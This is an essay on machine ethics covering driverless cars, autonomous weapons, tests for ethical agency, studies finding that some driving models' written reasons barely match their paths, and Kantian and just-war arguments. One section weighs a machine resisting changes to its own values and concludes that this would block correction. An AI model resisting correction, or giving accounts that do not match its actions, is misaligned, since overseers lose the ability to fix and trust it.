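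*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of different road users when it minimises risk. But people would still have to decide whose perspective should count, and when.

### A formal test for ethical agency

Winfield classed his robot as an explicit ethical agent because of how it chooses its actions. Classifying a machine this way is hard when its software is too complicated to inspect or its makers keep it secret. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, therefore proposed a test that an outside observer could apply.

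They start from what people expect of a machine, not from an ethical theory. A machine meets an expectation implicitly if it lacks the ability to violate it. If a toaster electrocutes someone, it has malfunctioned, not attempted murder. An explicit ethical agent has to meet two conditions:

1. A theory about which actions are ethical predicts some of the machine's behaviour, and does so better than any other known theory.
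2. Nobody can guarantee that the machine will always choose one of those actions.

The second condition reflects Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' view that if people can predict and control all of a machine's choices, the ethical decisions belong to those people. The condition may seem odd, since guaranteed good behaviour is normally desirable in a machine.

They also gave a formal version. Let *A* be the machine's options in some situation, *G_m* the options that the machine treats as permitted, *G_o* the options that we consider permitted, and *C* the options that would count as a malfunction. With slightly simplified notation, the main requirements are:

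$$\text{Implicit:}\quad A \setminus G_m = C \quad\text{and}\quad G_m \subseteq G_o$$

$$\text{Explicit:}\quad (A \setminus G_o) \setminus C \neq \varnothing$$

The first line means that the machine would be malfunctioning if it did anything it treats as forbidden, and that the options it permits really are permitted and are ethically equivalent to one another. The second line means that the machine could do something wrong without malfunctioning. An explicit agent must also sort its options consistently, permitting every option that is ethically equivalent to one it permits and never treating a right option and a wrong one as equivalent. No machine can be both kinds of agent in the same situation, because every wrong action by an implicit agent is a malfunction.

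A car that always brakes when it detects a child is an implicit agent, because its only other option is to drive on, which would be a malfunction. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues say the same of a car whose code makes it avoid people whenever possible, even when that is worse for its passenger.

But this verdict depends on what the manufacturer promises. If the company promises only that the car will usually brake, driving on is still wrong but no longer proves that the car is defective. Read literally, the definition now makes the car an explicit agent, though nobody has changed its software. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would presumably reply that unreliable brakes are not autonomy. However, they didn't define autonomy formally, and they accept our inability to predict or control a machine as evidence that it is autonomous. They called their definitions preliminary, and this seems to be a gap in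 them.

They named a vehicle with Arkin's ethical governor as an example of an implicit agent. This fits the simulated funeral, where attacking would have been a malfunction, but it fits the convoy less well. There, the governor approved a bomb that might have killed the people in a taxi, without checking whether missiles would have spared them. For anyone who thinks this was wrong, the governor wasn't an implicit agent in that situation, because it permitted an action they would not. It hardly seems to have been an explicit agent either, because it never compared the two options that differed most ethically. A machine that correctly applies a bad rule therefore has no obvious place in the definitions.

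Dyrkolbotn and colleagues discuss a machine that receives a table of numbers for possible outcomes and calculates which action has the best result. They call this machine an implicit agent, and would still call it one if it worked out the numbers itself, unless it did so autonomously. The trajectory planner works out its own numbers, but it uses formulas and weights that people chose, so on this account it is implicit, as is Winfield's robot. There is a good case that the planner is explicit by Moor's standard, because it represents harm and uses that information when principles conflict.

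In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) offer a way to understand this disagreement. They define ethical reasoning broadly, as processing information to solve an ethical problem, but judge its significance by how hard the problem is for the machine. For example, a machine might estimate patients' blood sugar from video and offer insulin when the estimate is above a certain level. Estimating blood sugar this way is a hard factual problem, but applying the insulin rule is a trivial ethical one.

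The planner's hardest problems are also factual: where the cyclist will go and how badly a crash would hurt her. Balancing total risk against equality is a hard ethical problem, but people solve it when they set the weights. A planner that worked out the balance, perhaps from many examples of good decisions, would solve much more of the ethical problem itself. Cave and colleagues describe a healthcare robot that learned from examples when protecting a patient's health should outweigh respecting the patient's wishes. Nobody could read such a rule in the code beforehand, so people would want the machine to explain it.

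### Cars that write out their reasons

Some recent driving software gives explanations. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes a description of what the car should do and why, and produces a path. The chip company Nvidia has released a series of these models called Alpamayo. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), researchers trained the model on a "Chain of Causation", text that links each driving decision to its causes. They also used reinforcement learning to make the reasoning more consistent with the path.

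But the explanation may have little influence on the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the part of Alpamayo that generates the path has access to the model's processing of the images as well as the text. So it could generate the path from the images and largely ignore the explanation. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these methods, reports that models tend to take this shortcut because it is easier than reasoning in words first.

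In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this by editing the reasoning that four models wrote about real traffic scenes and measuring how far the resulting paths moved. For example, they replaced "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" with a sentence saying that the path was clear. Any change in wording can shift a path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They then compared the results with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

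The figures below come from their results. The first two columns of numbers show how far the path moved, as a share of how far it moved when the cameras were blanked. The last column shows how often the car went to the side named in its unedited text.

| Model | Decision rewritten | Text deleted | Went the stated way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | about 0% | 71 of 155 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 scenes |
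| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| ORION | about 0% | 7% | too few scenes |

Alpamayo-1.5 was the most sensitive to the content of its text. Rewriting the decision in that text moved the model's path by an average of 0.64 metres, while blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres. But deleting the text had barely more effect than paraphrasing it, so the model seems able to reach much the same decision from the images alone.

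A model may be right to ignore a false explanation. If someone told a careful driver that the road was clear but she could see a pedestrian on it, we would want her to trust her eyes. A car that drove on because of an edited sentence would be dangerous. The small effects of the edits therefore don't prove that a model's true explanations play no part in its decisions.

The comparison of stated and actual directions avoids this problem because nobody edited the text. When the Alpamayo models' text stated a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side about half the time, no better than chance. Some of these mismatches may be misleading, because a car that nudges right around a parked truck on a road that curves left may still end up further left. But if the text were a good guide to the path, "left" and "right" scenes should still differ clearly on average, and for Alpamayo-1.5 the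 typical difference was one centimetre.

AutoVLA did much better, with its path matching the direction stated in its text in 89% of these scenes and in 187 of 202 scenes from another dataset. But in the second dataset, changing the content of the text had little effect on the path compared with deleting the text. The text and the path may both follow from the same source, such as the images or driving instructions the model receives. Its explanations would then usually match its actions without causing them.

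Manalu and colleagues also digitally removed the object a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, which suggests they do depend on what is in the images. But the new path didn't always match the new explanation.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, asked 13 models what mattered in a driving scene. For example, a green light might be the reason a car is moving, a pedestrian at the kerb would matter only if she stepped out, and a parked car might not matter at all. The best model answered 70.6% of 7,285 questions correctly, compared with the 45.8% expected from guessing. Four models scored worse than guessing, though the researchers counted answers in the wrong format as errors.

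A model's score on these questions barely correlated with how closely its paths matched those of real drivers. Alpamayo-1.5 produced some of the most accurate paths but answered only 37% of the questions correctly, about 34 percentage points below the general model it was built on. When Chembu and colleagues gave it contradictory explanations in one scene, its path stayed the same. But Manalu and colleagues found some effect over hundreds of scenes, so the explanations probably influence this model weakly rather than not at all.

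Engineers may be able to strengthen that influence. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) distinguished reasoning that improves a car's driving from reasoning that truthfully reflects how the car decides. With further training, they made a planner's reasoning 18% more faithful than training on path accuracy alone did, but only 4% more faithful than the best existing method did.

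### Measuring moral competence

The explanations in these experiments, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian", identify what the car is responding to but not why a pedestrian matters more than a traffic cone. A general language model can easily add that hitting the pedestrian could kill her, and companies have begun to put such models in cars. Researchers have therefore started to ask whether language models understand moral questions or only produce the right sort of text.

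In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues distinguished moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them for morally appropriate reasons). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises their worry as a "facsimile problem", in which a model could imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where Haas's co-author Joshua May works, the researchers consider competence important for safety because it is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep behaving well when many people rely on it.

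*Discerning What Matters* (2025) reports that language models generally did better than non-expert people on standard moral cases. But those cases already highlight the morally important facts, so they don't test whether a model can pick those facts out from irrelevant details. A self-driving car would have to do this, because its sensors take in a whole street without marking which details matter morally.

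*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. When researchers asked leading models to list what a good analysis of a moral case should cover, the models included 83–89% of the considerations that human writers had listed. Open-ended questions had not drawn out everything the models could contribute. This is good evidence that the models can identify what matters in a written case, but not that they would act on it.

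*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that the 13 language models it studied used the sophisticated moral language of highly principled adults, almost regardless of the model's size or the dilemma. Some models gave justifications that didn't match the actions they chose. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly argue that matching human verdicts is an inadequate test.

### What if the reasons did drive the behaviour?

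Dyrkolbotn and colleagues warned in 2018 that a machine might be able to give an ethical reason for almost anything it did. Different ethical theories can recommend the same action, so good behaviour with a good reason attached doesn't show which theory, if any, produced it. In their view, the chain of causes behind the behaviour is what matters.

If the written reasons were part of that chain, the verdict should change somewhat. If a car's path reliably followed from its assessment of who might be hurt, a theory based on that assessment might predict the car's behaviour better than any other, even though nobody could guarantee every choice it made. Such a car would meet both of Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' conditions and would also be an explicit ethical agent by Moor's standard.

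However, a machine can have reasons that cause its behaviour and still not reason well about ethics. Winfield's robot has something like such reasons, since it would stop intervening if someone changed the danger rating for falling into the hole from 10 to 0. But it can't question the rating or notice what the rule leaves out. It couldn't work out that saving one of two people is better than saving neither. The driving models have almost the opposite problem, because they can describe a situation in words but their descriptions may hardly affect where the car goes.

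Demanding that a car reason in words before every manoeuvre would be unfair, since human drivers, as Geisslinger and colleagues point out, mostly act on instinct and don't calculate risks. But if a friend tells a careful driver that she passes cyclists too closely, she can see why it matters and start leaving more room. A car with real moral reasoning should be able to do something similar and extend the change to situations nobody mentioned.

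Researchers could test for this by changing one fact at a time. If they replaced a child at the kerb with a cardboard figure, the car's explanation and path should both change, but changing only the colour of the child's coat should affect neither. They could then enter data showing a child hidden behind a van, and check whether the car slowed down both there and beside the next van, for which they had entered nothing.

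## Is it enough to do the right thing, or must it be done for the right reasons?

A car that passed tests like these would be responding to facts that matter morally. Some philosophers would still deny that it behaved ethically. They hold that an agent earns moral credit only by doing the right thing because it is right, and that a machine can't do anything for that reason. Their argument goes back to Immanuel Kant's example of a shopkeeper.

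### Honest because it pays

A shopkeeper could easily overcharge a child, but he charges everyone the same fair price because other customers might hear of any cheating and go elsewhere. The philosopher David Velleman compares him with a second shopkeeper, who would like to short-change his customers and refrains only because morality forbids it. Both are honest with their customers, but in Kant's terms the first acts in accordance with duty and the second acts from duty, and only the second man's honesty has "moral worth".

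Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, held that conforming to the moral law is not enough to make an action morally good. He thought that when someone conforms from a motive other than respect for that law, it is partly luck, because the same motive will sometimes produce a wrong action. A shopkeeper who is honest only because it is good for business, for example, has no reason not to cheat a stranger who will never come back.

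Moor's cash machine is like the first shopkeeper, in that honesty plays no part in what it does. But the shopkeeper at least has a reason for charging fairly, which is his profit, while the cash machine seems to have no reasons at all. The argument against calling machines ethical builds on this difference:

1. Behaviour is ethical in the full sense only if the agent does the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
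2. To act for a reason, an agent needs mental states such as beliefs and desires.
3. Driverless cars and autonomous weapons have no such states.
4. So when a car or a weapon spares someone, its behaviour is not ethical in the full sense.

Arkin would presumably reject the first premise, since he defines an ethical robot by its compliance with norms. Other defenders of machine ethics accept that premise but reject the second or the third.

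A strict follower of Kant would require even more than beliefs and desires. In *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, Ulgen (2017) lists four features of a rational agent: it can understand and reason, set moral rules and be subject to them, reason about what to do, and reflect on itself. Kant called a will autonomous when it gives itself its own law, but roboticists mean nearly the opposite when they call a machine autonomous, namely that it carries out decisions people have delegated to it. Ulgen adds that Kant's standard concerns the capacity for rational conduct, not the conduct itself. By that standard, never speeding doesn't make a car a moral agent, even though a driver who speeds past a school is still one.

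### A weapon that never makes a mistake

The argument so far implies only that machines deserve no moral credit, not that anyone should stop building them. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) went further and used the argument to object to deploying autonomous weapons.

Most objections to these weapons concern their mistakes, so better engineering could in principle answer them. Even the objection that nobody can write moral judgement down as rules is about weapons getting hard cases wrong. Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that would still apply to a weapon that never made mistakes.

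In just war theory, the body of thought about when and how people may fight, a state needs a just cause to go to war and must also fight *because* of that cause. Philosophers call this second requirement right intention. A government that answers an invasion only because it wants the invader's oil fields fails it. Purves and colleagues extended the requirement from governments to anyone who decides to kill in war. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, point out that Christian writers on war since Augustine have cared about the state of a soldier's will when he commits violence.

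Reasons matter in ordinary life. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) describes an example from Purves and colleagues about giving flowers to a woman called Mary. Giving them to cheer her up is generous, while giving them to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful, though a bystander would see no difference.

Their main example is a sociopathic soldier. He doesn't enjoy hurting people, but he never treats the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason against it. When his country is invaded, he joins the army to defend it, perhaps because he loves following orders. He kills scores of enemy soldiers, obeys the rules of distinction and proportionality, and is good at his job because nothing about it troubles him. Purves and colleagues expect most people to feel uneasy about sending this man to war, and argue that anyone who does should feel the same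 about sending an autonomous weapon. Real armies contain some sociopaths, but Purves and colleagues thought that failing to screen out a few was different from recruiting them as a matter of policy, and deploying autonomous weapons would also be a policy.

Purves and colleagues treated the lack of right reasons as a serious objection to such weapons, but one that could be outweighed if the weapons were morally much better than soldiers in other ways.

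Purves and colleagues also accepted the odd consequence that their objection applies to a landmine designed to spare civilians but not to an ordinary one. An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it. A mine with sensors that spared farmers and children would choose whom to kill, and it would choose without the right reasons. They agreed that sparing civilians would be a moral improvement, to be weighed against the objection. It is hard to imagine anyone who lives near a minefield giving the objection any weight. This doesn't refute the argument, but it suggests that the lack of right reasons matters very little when civilian lives depend on the choice of weapon.

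Two of the original three philosophers later conceded, with Skerker, that the argument "cuts both ways", because a weapon that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. The Russian pilots in Kherson presumably had very bad reasons for chasing civilians with drones. Skerker and colleagues wrote that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, this concern about reasons would favour replacing them with machines.

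Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that the concern about acting for the right reasons favours machines even if soldiers are mostly decent. He considers a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons morally preferable to troops who are likely, but not certain, to act for the right ones. In his view, the argument from reasons supports human soldiers only if they are ideal, and even then the lives machines could save might matter more.

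But Young's conclusion depends on how much worse a bad reason is than no reason. Suppose soldiers kill 100 enemy fighters, 90 of them for the right reasons and 10 out of hatred. With machines, all 100 would be killed for no reason, which removes the hatred from 10 killings but also the right reasons from 90. If the right reason counts for anything, using machines is better only if hatred is more than nine times as bad as the right reason is good. Someone who thinks good motives do little to improve a killing but hatred makes it much worse will agree with Young. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, is more dismissive and considers the original argument unsound.

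### Would the same argument rule out driverless cars?

Like autonomous weapons, driverless cars can't act for the right reasons, and lives depend on what they do. If lacking the right reasons counts against the weapons, it seems it should also count against a driverless taxi that brakes for a child. Purves and colleagues raised this parity objection themselves. They noticed that many people who dislike autonomous weapons have high hopes for driverless cars, and worried that any argument against the weapons would also rule out the cars.

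According to Dombrovszki, Purves and colleagues answered that people build driverless cars for a peaceful purpose, to make traffic safer, and that a car rarely makes life-and-death decisions, whereas a weapon makes them all the time. If these differences proved too weak, they were willing to accept that any machine making such decisions should have to clear "a high bar", and that perhaps none could.

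Dombrovszki finds both parts weak. He argues that enemy combatants are legitimate targets, so the comparison should count only civilians a weapon kills by accident, which makes the gap between weapons and cars much smaller. He also points out that Purves and colleagues never said how many lethal decisions would be too many. As for purpose, he argues that a country fighting a just war has the right to use weapons, and it might use autonomous ones to protect civilians and end the war sooner. He adds that commanders bear the responsibility in an army, so it might be enough for them to have the right intentions. The likeness to a sociopath doesn't surprise him, because armies want machines that follow directions without any moral sense.

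His point about legitimate targets seems to miss the argument because it leaves out lawful killings. Purves and colleagues were asking what reasons a killer should have when the killing is lawful. The sociopath in the example kills only people he is allowed to kill, and he is still supposed to make us uneasy.

They may be right that cars rarely face trolley cases, but a planner like that of Geisslinger and colleagues constantly divides risk between cyclists and passengers. Each decision shifts only a tiny amount of risk, but whereas a weapon might fire only once, a fleet makes an enormous number of these decisions, and some of the risks eventually lead to deaths.

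Purpose is a better basis for the distinction. Anyone who kills another person needs a justification, which the dead person's family could reasonably demand to hear, but nobody needs one for not running someone over. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian out of habit hasn't wronged the pedestrian. It would therefore make sense to require the right reasons for a decision to kill but not for a decision to brake.

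This supports treating the two machines differently, but it also narrows the objection, which would apply to a weapon only when it fires. It would not apply at all to the missile that can only call off an attack, because a person chose the target and had reasons, good or bad, for doing so. The objection could still apply to a car in an unusual crash. If the car's brakes failed and it steered into one pedestrian to save two others, its peaceful purpose would be unlikely to satisfy the family of the person it hit.

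Skerker and colleagues offer another explanation of why weapons are different. They suggest that soldiers on opposing sides have a kind of contract, under which each gives up the right not to be attacked by the other. On this view, soldiers give up that right only to agents who can reason about morality and understand the value of a human life. Skerker and colleagues think a machine can't understand that value, because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die. A commander who sends a machine to kill enemy soldiers therefore breaks the contract.

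This explanation doesn't extend to cars, because pedestrians never agree to let anyone run them over. It also gives no reason to object to how a weapon treats civilians, who haven't given anyone the right to kill them. And it depends on the disputed view that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal right to kill each other, whichever side is in the wrong. Skerker and colleagues were trying to explain why many people find these weapons grotesque and didn't expect to convince anyone who rejects that view. Robert Sparrow makes a related complaint in *Robots and Respect*. He accepts that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger than critics usually admit, at least in restricted settings, but still thinks something is ethically wrong with it. According to Skerker and colleagues, he believes a just attack requires a relationship between persons, in which the attacker recognises what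 makes the target liable to attack.

### Can something without a mind be a moral agent?

All these arguments assume that a car or a weapon can't have reasons. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson defended a similar view in *Computer Systems* (2011, first published in 2006). She identified five conditions in the traditional account of moral agency and concluded that computer behaviour meets four of them. When a car brakes for a child, for example, something inside the car causes a movement that affects a person. But the car lacks an intention to act, which Johnson thought could arise only from an agent's freedom.

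Johnson still distinguished computers from rocks. If a boulder rolls down a hill and just misses a hiker, nobody intended the miss. A car that stops for the hiker does so because people designed it to. She therefore called computer systems moral entities, which belong to the moral world through the people who make and use them, but not moral agents by themselves.

In 2021 Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, compared algorithms to "moral zombies" because they lack feeling. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but has no experiences. It screams and pulls its hand off a hot stove without feeling pain. Véliz argued that only a being that can feel pain and pleasure can understand what it means to cause them, and that moral agency requires this understanding. A car can store the information that a collision at 30 mph often breaks bones, but it doesn't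 know what a broken leg feels like.

According to Sparrow, even feeling might not be enough. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he argued that a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. A driver who kills a child may think about it for the rest of her life, even if she could not have prevented it. A soldier who has had to decide whether to fire into a crowd can speak about it with an authority that a machine producing the same sentences would lack. Sparrow concluded that engineers could at best give machines a shallow imitation of ethics.

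Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders had proposed a much less demanding standard in 2004. They argued that a system counts as an agent if it has three features:

- **Interactivity.** It responds to its surroundings and affects them.
- **Autonomy.** It can change its own state without an immediate outside cause.
- **Adaptability.** It can change the rules by which it behaves, for example by learning from experience.

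Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Their definition doesn't mention feelings, intentions or free will, and they use the term "mindless morality".

A driverless taxi is interactive and, in Floridi and Sanders's sense, autonomous. Whether it is adaptable depends on what one counts as part of the system. If its software stays fixed between updates, a single taxi learns nothing from its own trips, but the company's whole system of cars, simulators and training does learn. Floridi and Sanders expected this sort of result, because they thought agency always depended on the level of detail at which someone describes a system.

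By Floridi and Sanders's standard, even a computer virus that alters itself to evade detection and then shuts down a hospital would be a moral agent, though an evil one. They could accept this because they separated being the source of a wrong from being responsible for it, and they didn't think anyone should resent a virus. Neither they nor Johnson would say that a self-driving taxi deserves praise, so much of their disagreement seems to be about how much the word "agent" implies.

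Moor wanted to keep more of the ordinary meaning. He thought the demand for free will rested on the idea that people have a weak or base nature, which they must overcome to act well. He asked why engineers couldn't build robots that resist temptation automatically, which would make them "more like angels than we are". He again relied on his comparison with chess programs, which play well without free will.

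This is a problem for anyone who thinks that credit comes from resisting temptation. According to Velleman, one of the most puzzling claims in the *Groundwork* is that doing one's duty has a special value when one doesn't want to do it. By that standard, a robot that can't feel tempted could never earn the credit that the second shopkeeper earns. But Kant also described a "holy will", such as God's, which always does what is right without struggling against a contrary desire, and he didn't regard it as worse than ours. So Kant would disqualify Moor's robot because it has no will that acts on the moral law, not because it is never tempted.

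Moor himself thought the most serious objection was a practical one, that computers lack common sense. He also worried that robots without empathy would overlook human needs, and suggested giving them a database of those needs and of the behaviour that reveals them. A robot could then infer that a limping man is in pain without having felt pain itself. Véliz would say that the robot still doesn't understand why the man's pain matters.

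Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects to Moor's scheme. In his view, the lesser kinds of ethical agent, such as the cash machine and the braking car, aren't agents at all. He allows that there could be moral machines, but they would have to be full moral agents, not just models of moral behaviour. If he is right, calling a car an "implicit ethical agent" is a bit like calling a painted fire a weak fire. Moor could reply that his scheme sorts machines by the role ethics plays in them, which is useful to engineers whether or not the machines are called agents. That seems a fair defence, but it leaves open whether a machine at the lower levels acts or is only used by people.

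### Reasons without experience

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, takes a middle position. She accepts the demanding view that a moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, but argues that this doesn't require consciousness.

She uses "consciousness" to mean experience, such as the way pain hurts. She accepts that a moral agent must be able to use the information it has in reasoning and memory, but denies that doing so always involves experience. Someone who believes that Switzerland is a country relies on that belief when packing a passport for Zurich, but holding the belief doesn't feel like anything. A person can also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without longing for it. If beliefs and desires like these are enough for acting on a reason, a machine's lack of experience doesn't show that it has no reasons.

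Semler also argues that an agent could possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding without being conscious. Concepts that depend closely on experience, such as pain, are harder for her view to explain than abstract ones such as equality. She doesn't say that any existing machine is a moral agent. One requirement she suggests is that anything with a concept should be able to combine it freely with others. If it can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary, it should also be able to think that dogs are scary and cats are cute. A network that labels pedestrians may not be able to do even this.

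Acting for the right reasons also doesn't seem to require being able to state them. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes this is wrong. Nomy Arpaly, a philosopher at Brown University, argues that Huck still deserves moral credit because he is responding to Jim's humanity. This helps the case for machines a little, because it suggests that a car might act for the right reason without being able to explain it.

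But an agent must still respond to what makes the act right. Huck responds to Jim being a person, which is what makes it right to help him, whereas a simple braking system responds to a shape. A driver who brakes for a figure at the kerb stops worrying when she finds out it is a shop dummy, because she was worried about someone being hurt. A planner that estimates injuries comes closer to this, since its estimate would change if the figure turned out to be a dummy, but it still minimises that estimate only because someone programmed it to.

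### Habits instead of rules

Don Howard, the philosopher who defended Arkin's design in discussing the Kunduz bombing, thinks that machines can have something like virtue. In *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, he proposes adding machine learning to Arkin's rules so that a machine gradually forms "habits of moral response". He compares this to raising children, and hopes that a machine could also develop a moral sense flexible enough to handle situations that no rule covers.

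Arkin dislikes this approach because learned habits are hard to inspect. An operator couldn't reliably predict what the machine would do, and the machine couldn't reconstruct its reasons afterwards. Howard replies that people are somewhat unpredictable too, and rationalise their actions when pressed to justify them, so he asks why anyone should demand more from a robot.

One answer is that a hidden behavioural flaw in one weapon would be in every copy of it, like the flaw in Cruise's cars. The point about rationalisation is also a problem for defenders of machine virtue. If people often make up their reasons afterwards, that may show that people act for the right reasons less often than they think, not that machines do so more often.

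Aristotle, whose ethics Howard is adapting, held that a person acts virtuously only if he knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and unchanging character. Training could plausibly give a machine something like that character. Howard says little about how it could lead a machine to choose an act for its own sake, the condition that Kant's first shopkeeper fails.

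### What happens if someone removes the scruple?

The firmness that Aristotle asked for suggests a test. If a restraint really belongs to an agent, it should survive attempts to remove it. A surgeon who cares whether her patients suffer would refuse a pill that would stop her caring, even though it might help her sleep. When she judges the offer, she still cares about her patients and can foresee what would happen to them if she took the pill.

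Arkin's governor has nothing like this. If an operator deactivates the constraint protecting hospitals, the other constraints still work. Howard points out that the robot would warn an operator that an attack might be a war crime, but the operator could ignore the warning and engineers could remove it. He also notes that another country's military could build the same robot to fire when in doubt instead of holding fire.

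Learned restraint can't be turned off with a single switch, but it is hardly safer. One software release made Waymo's cars start passing stopped school buses, and nothing in their earlier caution prevented it.

Temptation is much less of a problem for the governor. Kant's shopkeeper will cheat when it pays, but the governor has no interests to appeal to, so nobody can bribe or frighten it into attacking a hospital. Its restraint is more reliable than the shopkeeper's in this respect, though less reliable than the surgeon's in another. A weapon's owners are the people most likely to remove its restraint.

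However, a machine that passed the test would be more dangerous. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, distinguishes acting autonomously from having autonomy. A weapon that acts autonomously makes complicated decisions within limits that people have set, while one with autonomy could reflect on those limits and reject them. He thinks this would make it too unpredictable to use. If Waymo's cars had resisted changes to their software, the company couldn't have corrected how they behaved around school buses. Moor sees it as an advantage of ethical robots that people can repair or reprogram them when they go wrong.

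The test may well capture something true about conscience, but it would make a terrible engineering requirement, because a machine disposed to protect its scruples would protect bad ones too. An engineer can't be certain that a new weapon's values are right, so she has good reason to keep the power to change them.

Engineers could make a restraint hard to remove in safer ways, such as Arkin's two-key rule for changing the stored laws of war. A manufacturer could also let commanders add prohibitions freely but not delete any. This would protect hospitals from an impatient operator. But that protection would come from the people who designed and control the safeguards, so it would be evidence of their conscience and not the machine's.

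People of conscience don't resist every change either. The surgeon who refuses the pill might change her mind about a painful procedure if a colleague showed her that it spared patients worse pain later. She responds to reasons and resists other kinds of influence. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot would need to respond appropriately when people blame it for its mistakes, which would be a step towards responding to reasons. But a robot that changed only when it found the criticism convincing would bring back Bellaby's problem, because everyone's safety would depend on its ability to recognise a good argument.

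Another reply to the test is that human scruples also come from outside. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) says that autonomous weapons aren't morally autonomous because they "inherit their goals from us" and can't choose principles to live by. Children inherit most of their goals too, from families they didn't choose, and we still give a kind adult credit when her parents made her that way. People's scruples aren't entirely secure, either. Armies train recruits to overcome their reluctance to kill, and propaganda has persuaded many ordinary people that their neighbours deserve no mercy.

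So having designers doesn't by itself rule a machine out. A better distinction is that people can question the values they were given. A man whose parents taught him to hate the people across the border may meet some of them, come to like them, and decide that his parents were wrong. Not everyone does this, but most people could. Arkin's governor can't examine its constraints, and Winfield's robot can't question its danger ratings. If a future machine could revise its values in response to good reasons, it would no longer count against the machine that engineers gave it those values, though it would also have some of the autonomy that worries Bellaby.

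### Three different judgements

The question of whether a machine has behaved ethically runs together three judgements:

- whether what it did was right
- whether it deserves credit
- whether its designers deserve credit

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill separated the rightness of an act from its motive. He wrote that a man who saves someone from drowning does what is right, whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid. His motive affects our opinion of him but not of the rescue. Some philosophers disagree. Michael Slote, for example, holds that an act is right only if it comes from a good motive, so the rescuer who hopes to be paid would not have acted rightly.

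The first judgement doesn't require a driverless car to be an agent if we interpret it as Purves and colleagues did. They admitted that asking what such a car should do might sound as confused as asking what an avalanche should do, but suggested that the question is about which movement of the car would have the morally better result, or how its programmers should have designed it.

The three judgements can come apart in several ways:

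| What happens | Right result? | Credit for the one who did it? | Credit for the designers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver brakes because a child might be hurt | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
| Kant's first shopkeeper charges a child fairly | Yes | Little | Not applicable |
| A car brakes because its engineers wanted to protect children | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| A car brakes because its makers were afraid of lawsuits | Yes | Disputed | Little |
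| A missile misses a hospital because its motor fails | Yes | None | None |

The two cars in the table could run identical software. A company that makes its cars cautious only because crashes are expensive is like Kant's first shopkeeper, and its caution is insecure for the same reason. If it found that a slightly less careful car earned more money and caused no more lawsuits, it would have no reason to keep the careful one. Real companies have mixed motives, and the engineer who tests the brakes may care about children much more than the manager who sets her budget. But if nobody involved cares about the child, the car can't make up for that, and nothing in the arrangement protects her for her own sake.

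Credit is harder to assign when nobody planned the good behaviour, as when a trained car slows down for people looking at their phones. Its designers deserve some credit for a training method that led to caution, much as a teacher deserves some for a good decision her pupil makes years later. But praising them for that particular act would be going too far, and most people would hesitate to praise the car. Purves and colleagues called this a "merit gap", in which a machine does something admirable and there is nobody to reward. They thought it much less worrying than having nobody to blame.

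Judging the act separately from the agent removes some of the disagreement. Arkin can claim that a robot's conduct is better than a soldier's, and Johnson can agree while denying that the robot is a moral agent. Moor can call a machine ethically competent without claiming that it deserves thanks. But this separation doesn't resolve the objection from Purves and colleagues, who think that reasons bear on whether a killing is acceptable, not only on what we should think of the killer. Anyone who shares that view will find something wrong with an autonomous weapon even if it has hit only lawful targets. The same person could consistently ride in a driverless taxi, as long as it only has to avoid people.

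## If the machine is not a moral agent, who answers for the harm, and does the word matter?

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a case in which a machine does a wrong for which no person can fairly answer. If a machine kills a child and there is no one to blame, her parents may never get an explanation or an apology, and the people who could prevent the next death have less reason to try. Having no one to thank when a machine does something admirable does little harm by comparison.

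### Programmer, commander, machine

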